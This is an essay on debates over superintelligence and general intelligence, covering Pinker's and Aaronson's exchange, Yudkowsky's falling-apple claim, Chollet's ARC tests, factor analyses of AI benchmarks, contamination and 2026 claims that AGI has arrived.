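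Pinker answers that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics, and he thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to a world government. In Pinker's view, a machine that gave such advice would not deserve to be called superintelligent, even if it took only seconds.

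This is a fair objection to calling the fast Einstein superintelligent in virtually all domains. It is weaker against Aaronson's larger example, in which specialists in many fields work at the same speed. Mateus Araújo, a commenter on the blog, remarked that a system that discovered relativity in an afternoon would be impressive enough even if its politics were naive.

### Speed, search and experiments

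Pinker also doubts that speed would help much. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, an exhaustive search that runs a thousand times faster can only reach theories about ten bits longer. Scientists succeed because they search the right tiny part of this space, which depends on how well they think.

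Aaronson replies that he gives the simulated Einstein all of the real one's talent for finding shortcuts before speeding him up. Pinker's argument would apply to a fast machine that searched blindly, but nobody had proposed such a machine.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a better objection in the comments. Speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejects relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepts that a sped-up Einstein would have produced general relativity within about a week, but doubts that anyone can say how much more would have followed. The real Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that did not work. If a great scientist has only a limited number of great ideas, speeding him up would produce them sooner but would not produce more of them. Aaronson finds it implausible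 that Einstein would have added so little given a thousand more years and access to all of modern knowledge, but he has no evidence beyond this judgement.

Pinker's last argument is that particle accelerators and clinical trials can run only as fast as physical processes allow, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Kelly had used the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He noted that cells take days, months or years to respond in experiments, and that a simulation can run faster than a cell only by leaving something out.

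The table gives the calculated overall gain from thinking a thousand times faster when experiments take as long as before.

| Share of research time spent on experiments | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

Pinker and Kelly are therefore right about biology, but mathematics needs no experiments. The calculation also assumes that the faster scientists run the same experiments one after another. Better thinkers might need fewer experiments or run many at once. Aaronson had allowed for the delay from the start. His simulated Einstein proposes experiments to human physicists, then waits what feels to him like an excruciatingly long time for the results.

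### Pinker and Aaronson on g and Superman

In July 2022 the discussion turned to g, the general factor of intelligence. The writer Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker defends g as a measure of differences between people, and had asked why it could not rise well beyond the human maximum. Aaronson passed her question to Pinker and published his answer.

Pinker compares g to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines may tend to have better sound systems too, so a single rating can be useful, but it does not explain how an engine works or how to build a "supervehicle". He adds that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it would have existed since the 1970s, when short programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person but could not cure cancer.

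He is right that g is a poor basis for extrapolation, because it describes how people's test scores vary together, not what produces them. But superintelligence does not have to mean more g. We can define it without extrapolating from the differences between people, just as we can define a fast aeroplane without extrapolating from the differences between birds.

Pinker also likens superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argues that being able to imagine and recognise a being who flies, sees through walls and has enormous strength does not show that one advanced physiology could provide all these powers, or that larger doses of steroids would lead to it. Engineers build aeroplanes and X-ray machines separately, using different technologies.

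Aaronson takes this as a concession that superintelligence is a coherent idea, and that only its physical possibility is in doubt. He then asks why the human brain should be anywhere near the physical limit. The birth canal and the need to move about limited its size, and the body could supply it with only so much energy. Natural selection also did not favor skill at algebraic number theory. A machine would not face these restrictions. The argument makes it very likely that better minds are physically possible, though it does not show that anyone knows how to build one.

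He answers the Superman analogy by pointing to the digital computer. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have thought it absurd that one device would play music, store books, send messages and do difficult calculations. Each of these was a hard problem, but the computer does them all. The example shows that one device can sometimes combine many difficult abilities, but not that the abilities that make up intelligence can be combined in this way.

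Pinker replied that technologies also fail because they are difficult and offer little benefit. The nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people once predicted never arrived. He gave driving as an example of a single hard task, and thought machines were years, if not decades, from surpassing people at it. He also saw no reason to build a copy of a whole human when a tool for each job would do. His argument is about difficulty and demand, so superintelligence could still be possible even if he was right.

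### Predictions that events have tested

Some of these arguments included predictions. Pinker wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show off what it could do, because the program was not set up to handle people's intentions. People now use its successors for all three. For driverless cars, "years" was a better guess than "decades", since Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

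Aaronson expected people to know by 2030 whether larger language models could produce original mathematical proofs. Larger models can now produce such proofs. He had used proving the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a narrow goal someone might give a machine. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used AI to prove it, and a computer has checked every step of the proof. One of Aaronson's commenters had guessed that scaling up GPT would not lead to superhuman mathematics or programming, and that if it did, the world would "turn upside down in short order". The guess about mathematics looks wrong, but the world has changed less abruptly than the commenter expected.

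Kelly predicted that no AI would be general-purpose, and that an all-round mind would do several things passably but "none of them very well". Some systems now both reach gold-medal standard in mathematics olympiads and write software, which is evidence against this. He also claimed that only tissue much like the brain's could produce very human-like thinking. Language models on silicon chips now hold conversations that people can mistake for human ones, though this doesn't show that the processes behind them are human-like.

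Other claims remain untested. Nobody has run a thousand Einsteins, and no one has shown how far science would speed up if they did.

### General relativity from a falling apple

The need for experiments would limit a superintelligence less if it could learn more from data that people already have. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 story, "That Alien Message", that people use only a tiny part of the information in front of them. In the story, the average IQ is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in patterns that encode pictures. The pictures arrive years apart, and the world's scientists study every detail while they wait for the next one. They conclude that beings outside their universe are sending the pictures, work out the physics of the outer world and eventually outwit the senders, for whom very little time has passed. Yudkowsky wanted readers to see how people might look to a much faster mind.

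He also claimed that a superintelligence with perfect reasoning and a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

In 2023 a blogger who writes as titotal examined this claim and concluded that no intelligence could deduce general relativity from such pictures, because they do not contain the necessary information. Some arithmetic supports this. At 30 frames per second, an apple that starts from rest falls about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 millimetres by the third. Any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly, so three frames cannot show whether the acceleration is constant. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by about one part in a billion. Over a fall of 22 millimetres, that difference is less than the width of an atom, while one pixel might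 cover a millimetre. Einstein was also guided by the fact that all objects fall at the same rate, which a single apple cannot show.

A defender can answer that Yudkowsky said only that the machine would consider the theory. But an ideal reasoner like Solomonoff's predictor does this trivially, because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before it sees any data. A machine with limited computing power would have to pick out general relativity from a vast number of theories that fit the frames equally well, and nothing in the frames would favour it. The frames contain millions of bits, but nearly all of them describe things like the apple's colour.

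Araújo gives a more plausible example in his comment on Aaronson's debate. Special relativity, he points out, needed only Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which physicists had by 1862. A superintelligence could have discovered it then, 43 years before Einstein. General relativity also needed Newton's theory of gravity and some geometry that mathematicians developed without experiments, so it might have come 53 years early. Physicists could have tested it against Mercury's orbit. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had reported in 1859 that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

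In this case people had the evidence for decades before anyone understood it, so better thinking alone could have saved half a century. Some other discoveries in physics had to wait for new data. General relativity allows a universe to expand or contract, but nobody could have told from the data of 1862 which ours was doing, because astronomers did not measure the speed of another galaxy until 1912.

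## From 2019: what AI systems tested on many tasks show

Pinker expected people to build separate gadgets for separate goals. His view became easier to test once companies built single systems that attempt almost any task in text, images or code, but testers still have to decide what to measure. In 2019 Chollet objected that AI researchers mostly compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games. A developer with unlimited practice data can raise a program's score at one game as high as they like, but the program may still be unable to learn anything else.

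Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills at tasks it did not prepare for. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)].

Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is the share of the information needed to solve the new cases that is missing from a solution to the practice cases. If an exam only repeats the practice questions, its generalisation difficulty is 0, and a student who memorised the answers gets no credit.

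Suppose two systems learn to solve the same 80% of some new puzzles. One had 2,000 bits of relevant knowledge and experience, and the other had 2 million. The first is then a thousand times more intelligent at this task.

Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of shortest programs, which are uncomputable. It is also unclear how to count the relevant knowledge in a language model trained on much of the internet. Chollet therefore designed a test to hold knowledge and experience roughly constant.

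### The ARC tests

In the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In one task, the first grid of each pair contains closed green loops, and the second is the same grid with the loops filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks rely on things nearly everyone knows, such as how to count and what an object is. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old tasks should help very little.

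ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, appeared in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and the best solved 24% of the hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the next winner's score as 91.25%. One entry that year was a network with 76 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. It was trained only on these puzzles, yet it scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

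*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, argues that a test built so tightly around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. The small network's result supports this.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is broader. It consists of 135 simple video games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. At first, the best AI systems could do almost nothing. According to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from that spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%.

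The gap closed within months. The table gives some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
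| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

### What GPT-6 Astra's score measures

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

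The adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard set-up and 96.7% with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem, which the company had run into in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but did badly at puzzle games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

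The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who remember their train of thought from one move to the next. But ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage with the standard set-up, which also treats every company's models alike. The choice of set-up can change which model ranks higher. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% in the standard set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra's best score is higher than Claude Fable 5.2's.

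Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for only those people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected that machines, even when they won, would need to explore far more than people.

By Chollet's definition, this is strong evidence of intelligence, because Astra needed little experience of each game. But the definition also takes into account what a system knew beforehand. Astra had learned from a vast amount of text and may have practised on similar games, since some of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public. Chollet and colleagues had warned that AI reasoning still depended on how much knowledge a model's training covered, which creates new forms of contamination. A model might do well on hidden tasks because it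 had trained on many similar ones. People also bring decades of experience and a long evolutionary history to the games, and nobody knows how to compare the two kinds of preparation.

Astra was less efficient with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is about $139 per game if it played all 135 and more if it played fewer. ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they completed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

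ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations in which people need intelligence. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027 that requires new ideas.

### Whether AI abilities form one dimension

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI systems by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) as tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that the analogy with human testing is mathematical, not cognitive. A factor shows which scores rise together, regardless of how the models work internally.

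*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early analyses. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three correlated factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed a much larger sample and found a single factor that contributed heavily to every test, along with a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* presented two more analyses in 2026.

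| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 65.6% of the variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | General factor with 75% of the variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% of the variance |

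The three general-factor shares range from 65.6% to 90%, above the 40–60% typical of people. If five tests all correlated with one another at 0.875, the first component would account for 90% of the variance, but few human tests correlate that strongly.

The highest figure is the least reliable, because it comes from only nineteen models and five tests: school word problems, competition mathematics, short programming tasks, doctoral-level science and a general exam. A harder general exam, which was not among the five, correlated at only 0.04 with the programming tasks. With only nineteen models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, so the two abilities might be unrelated or moderately related.

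There can be other factors alongside a large first one. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components were larger than random data would normally produce. A single number can also miss large differences between tests. GPT-5.6 beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 by almost nine points on ARC-AGI-2 and lost to it by 65 on ARC-AGI-3. If one ability determined both scores, the same model would lead on both tests. Part of the 65-point gap may come from the set-up, but GPT-5.6 would still have been far behind with three times its score.

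*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests that its general factor is so strong partly because popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. Most consist of short text questions with definite answers. Psychologists responded to the same suspicion about their own tests by using more varied ones. A comparable study of AI would need to include tasks as varied as drawing, folding laundry and running a shop for a year.

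### Why the scores rise together

This is partly because these samples mix very weak models with very strong ones. Suppose that four abilities are unrelated among models of the same generation, and that we pool equal numbers of old and new models, where the new ones score four standard deviations higher on every test. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) In the pooled sample, any two tests correlate at 0.8, and the first component accounts for 85% of the variance. Testing toddlers together with adults would have a similar effect, which is why psychologists usually compare people of the same age.

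Newer models have improved at everything because they are often larger and are trained on more and better data with more computing power. In Burnell's sample, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size explained about 25% of the differences in the general factor, and the relationship was curved. Size is therefore an important common cause but leaves much unexplained.

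Scores on different tasks can also rise together because developers set out to improve all of them. If a company collects training data for mathematics, programming and law in the same year, its next model will improve at all three, even if nothing it learns about one helps with the others. Thomson's argument about human test scores applies here too, because a table of correlations cannot distinguish this case from one in which a single capacity improved.

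Engineers can test whether intelligence is a single capacity or a collection of separate skills more directly than psychologists can, because they can train two otherwise similar models on different material. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues did this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024). Adding computer code to a model's training text improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and its programming performance about twelvefold. Some of what a model learns from code therefore carries over to other tasks, but far more is specific to programming. This result fits neither a single capacity that all practice strengthens equally nor a collection of separate skills.

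### The Epoch index and what it leaves out

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then chooses the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 73%. The method lets researchers compare models that took different tests. But it assumes that one number describes each model, so the existence of the index is not evidence that AI ability has one dimension.

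In a 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch looked for a second dimension after overall capability. The pattern that stood out was shared by Anthropic's Claude models, which did better than their overall capability would predict at tasks that require a long series of actions, and worse at images and mathematics. This second dimension partly describes how one company trains its models, which is another sign that these factors need not correspond to natural divisions of the mind.

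A year later, a similar difference appeared outside the benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. The two models in the title were roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, an analysis of a data centre.

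These tasks all came from one organisation, and its own staff marked them, so another employer might have found a smaller gap or a different order. Still, models that tie on the index, an average of many benchmarks, differed by 17 points on these tasks, which is a reason not to predict performance at a job from the index alone.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence of how far one system's ability can reach in a difficult subject. Epoch runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems whose top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%.

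The Riemann hypothesis is different because nobody knew the answer in advance. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for x above about 2,700, the formula's error is always less than (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π). Up to ten billion, the formula estimates 455,055,615 primes and the actual count is 455,052,511. The error is 3,104, well below the limit of about 92,000. A computer can check any particular x, but showing that the limit holds for every x requires a proof.

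*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. He guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's maintainers certified it the next day.

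This is strong evidence against the view that language models only rearrange what they have read, but weaker evidence that a machine can answer any question. A person chose the problem and the initial approach, and mathematicians had spent more than 150 years developing the surrounding theory. Successes also attract more attention than failures, so a list of solved problems does not show how many others the systems tried and failed to solve. FrontierMath is more informative because its score includes the failures.

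The successes also did not all come from one system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that an internal model more capable than Astra produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Astra then put the proof into a form a computer could check. Combining the best results of several models can make AI as a whole look more general than any one of them.

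### Whether success depends on being able to check answers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspects that current systems do best where answers can be verified. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) praises the model for building symbolic descriptions of the games it plays, but expects many failures at open-ended tasks in the real world. Wei had proposed a similar general rule, verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify.

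The way companies train models gives a good reason to expect this. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A program can check a mathematical proof quickly and is almost never wrong, but someone has to read a whole research report to judge whether it covers what matters, and two good judges may disagree.

The results so far fit this explanation. Models do extremely well at proofs, problems with a definite answer, and games that signal a win. They do less well at Epoch's research tasks. One of their faults there is failing to pick out the key findings, which is very hard for a program to detect.

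The comparison is not entirely fair. A benchmark needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, so nearly all recorded successes are on checkable tasks, whether or not models are better at those tasks. Epoch's tasks also differ from benchmark tasks in length, the standard they set and how much background knowledge they need. A convincing test would give models pairs of tasks that people find equally hard, where only one task in each pair is easy to check.

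AI systems also fail some tasks whose results are easy to check. In Terminal-Bench, a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and test programs check the results. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 57.9% on the latest version and 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. No common standard shows the two tests to be equally difficult, but the research mathematics in FrontierMath would seem harder to most people.

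Robots are a clearer example. LeCun has long argued that success with language and mathematics says little about intelligence in the physical world, where machines cannot match a cat. It is easy to check whether a robot has emptied a dishwasher, but each attempt takes minutes and may break the plates, whereas a program can attempt thousands of proofs at once. Wei's conditions for a useful score include speed and the ability to run many checks in parallel, so his law implies that robots are weak because they cannot practice quickly or often enough. LeCun thinks there is a more basic problem, that the systems lack a model of how the world behaves, in which case faster simulators will not be enough.

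Forecasting is an intermediate case because developers can test a method only on past questions. AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith think inferring ability from benchmarks is unsound. When test questions or their answers get into the training data, a model may score highly only because it was trained on them. They cite experiments in which researchers hid incorrect answer options and commercial models could still guess them, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in the models' training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in every case.

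Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, on which leading systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 after an audit found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that is not public, when it came out. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference.

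They also overstate another finding. OpenAI's auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined, but they had chosen those problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Some of the faulty tests also rejected correct programs, which made scores too low, whereas contamination makes them too high.

Landgrebe and Smith add Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Some companies privately tried many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. This is a fair criticism of leaderboards. But as Landgrebe and Smith accept, a bad measurement does not show that the ability is missing, and it cannot prove that general intelligence is impossible.

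Contamination, where the answers to a test appear in the training data, can't explain solutions to open problems in mathematics. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis or the cycle double cover conjecture existed to be included in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail at "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or part of a word), and 17 million lines of new and correct proof are such a sequence. A model may have seen every technique in the proof before, but most of what mathematicians do is combine known techniques to settle new questions.

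They could reply that mathematics is one of what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit rules can capture, and that their argument is about open-ended human life. That reply is consistent with their theory, but it also means that their objection to benchmarks is separate from their objection to general intelligence, since even a perfectly clean test in mathematics or programming would not change their minds. Only evidence from long projects that involve shifting goals and other people could do that, and Epoch's results on such projects still favour the sceptics.

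### Whether artificial general intelligence has arrived

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

Whether they were right depends on the definition of general intelligence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks had already argued in *Nature* in February that current language models are generally intelligent. They argue that the models have broad abilities by human standards, and they do not require a system to be perfect or to think as people do. ARC Prize's definition requires a system to be able to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra met that standard in a collection of small games,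 which cover far fewer skills than a person can acquire. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks, and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of general intelligence.

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, scores AI systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten areas, each worth 10%, based on later versions of Carroll's model of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both did well in general knowledge and scored nothing for storing new long-term memories, but only GPT-5 did well in mathematics.

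The breakdown by area is more useful than the total because it shows what is missing. The total gives each area equal weight, which is only a convention. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in memory would score 90%, which sounds almost human, but a person unable to form new memories could not do most jobs. If we multiplied the ten scores, as Armstrong did with his three abilities, the same system would score zero. The areas also come from factor analysis of how people differ, which misses abilities that everyone shares, such as staying on task through a long day of ordinary work.

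Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject all such totals because nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weight the many goals and environments a system may face. If one reasonable formula gives a machine a score of 3.56, another equally reasonable formula will give it a very different score. In their view, general intelligence is therefore a matter of degree along many dimensions, with no single point at which a system acquires it.

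Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses form patterns not seen in people. An image classifier that recognises thousands of kinds of object may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool every human being without showing that human beings are stupid. They disagree with critics who treat the errors as proof that the system understands nothing. They conclude that a bizarre mistake on one task is not evidence against a system's general intelligence, and that a high score on one task, such as an IQ test, is not evidence for it.

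The first half of this is slightly overstated. One odd mistake proves little, but mistakes that recur across many kinds of work, like those in Epoch's study, limit what people can rely on a system to do. The comparison with illusions is still useful because it shifts attention from how strange an error looks to how often it occurs and how much harm it does.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence, arguing that one number loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. The factor analyses weaken this argument somewhat. AI abilities are strongly correlated across the usual benchmarks, so one number loses little information about performance on those tests. But the benchmarks cover a small part of what people do, and the correlations may weaken as researchers add other kinds of tests.

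Weights don't matter when one system is better than another at everything, as CITP's reply to Kelly pointed out. GPT-6 is better than GPT-5.6 on all three ARC tests, but no machine is yet better than people at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that none will be while machines and brains work so differently, because each will keep some strengths the other lacks. ARC-AGI-3 is a reason to be cautious about predicting those strengths. Its designers chose games that people could solve and machines could not, but within six months of its release a machine was playing them in fewer moves than most of the people who had finished them.
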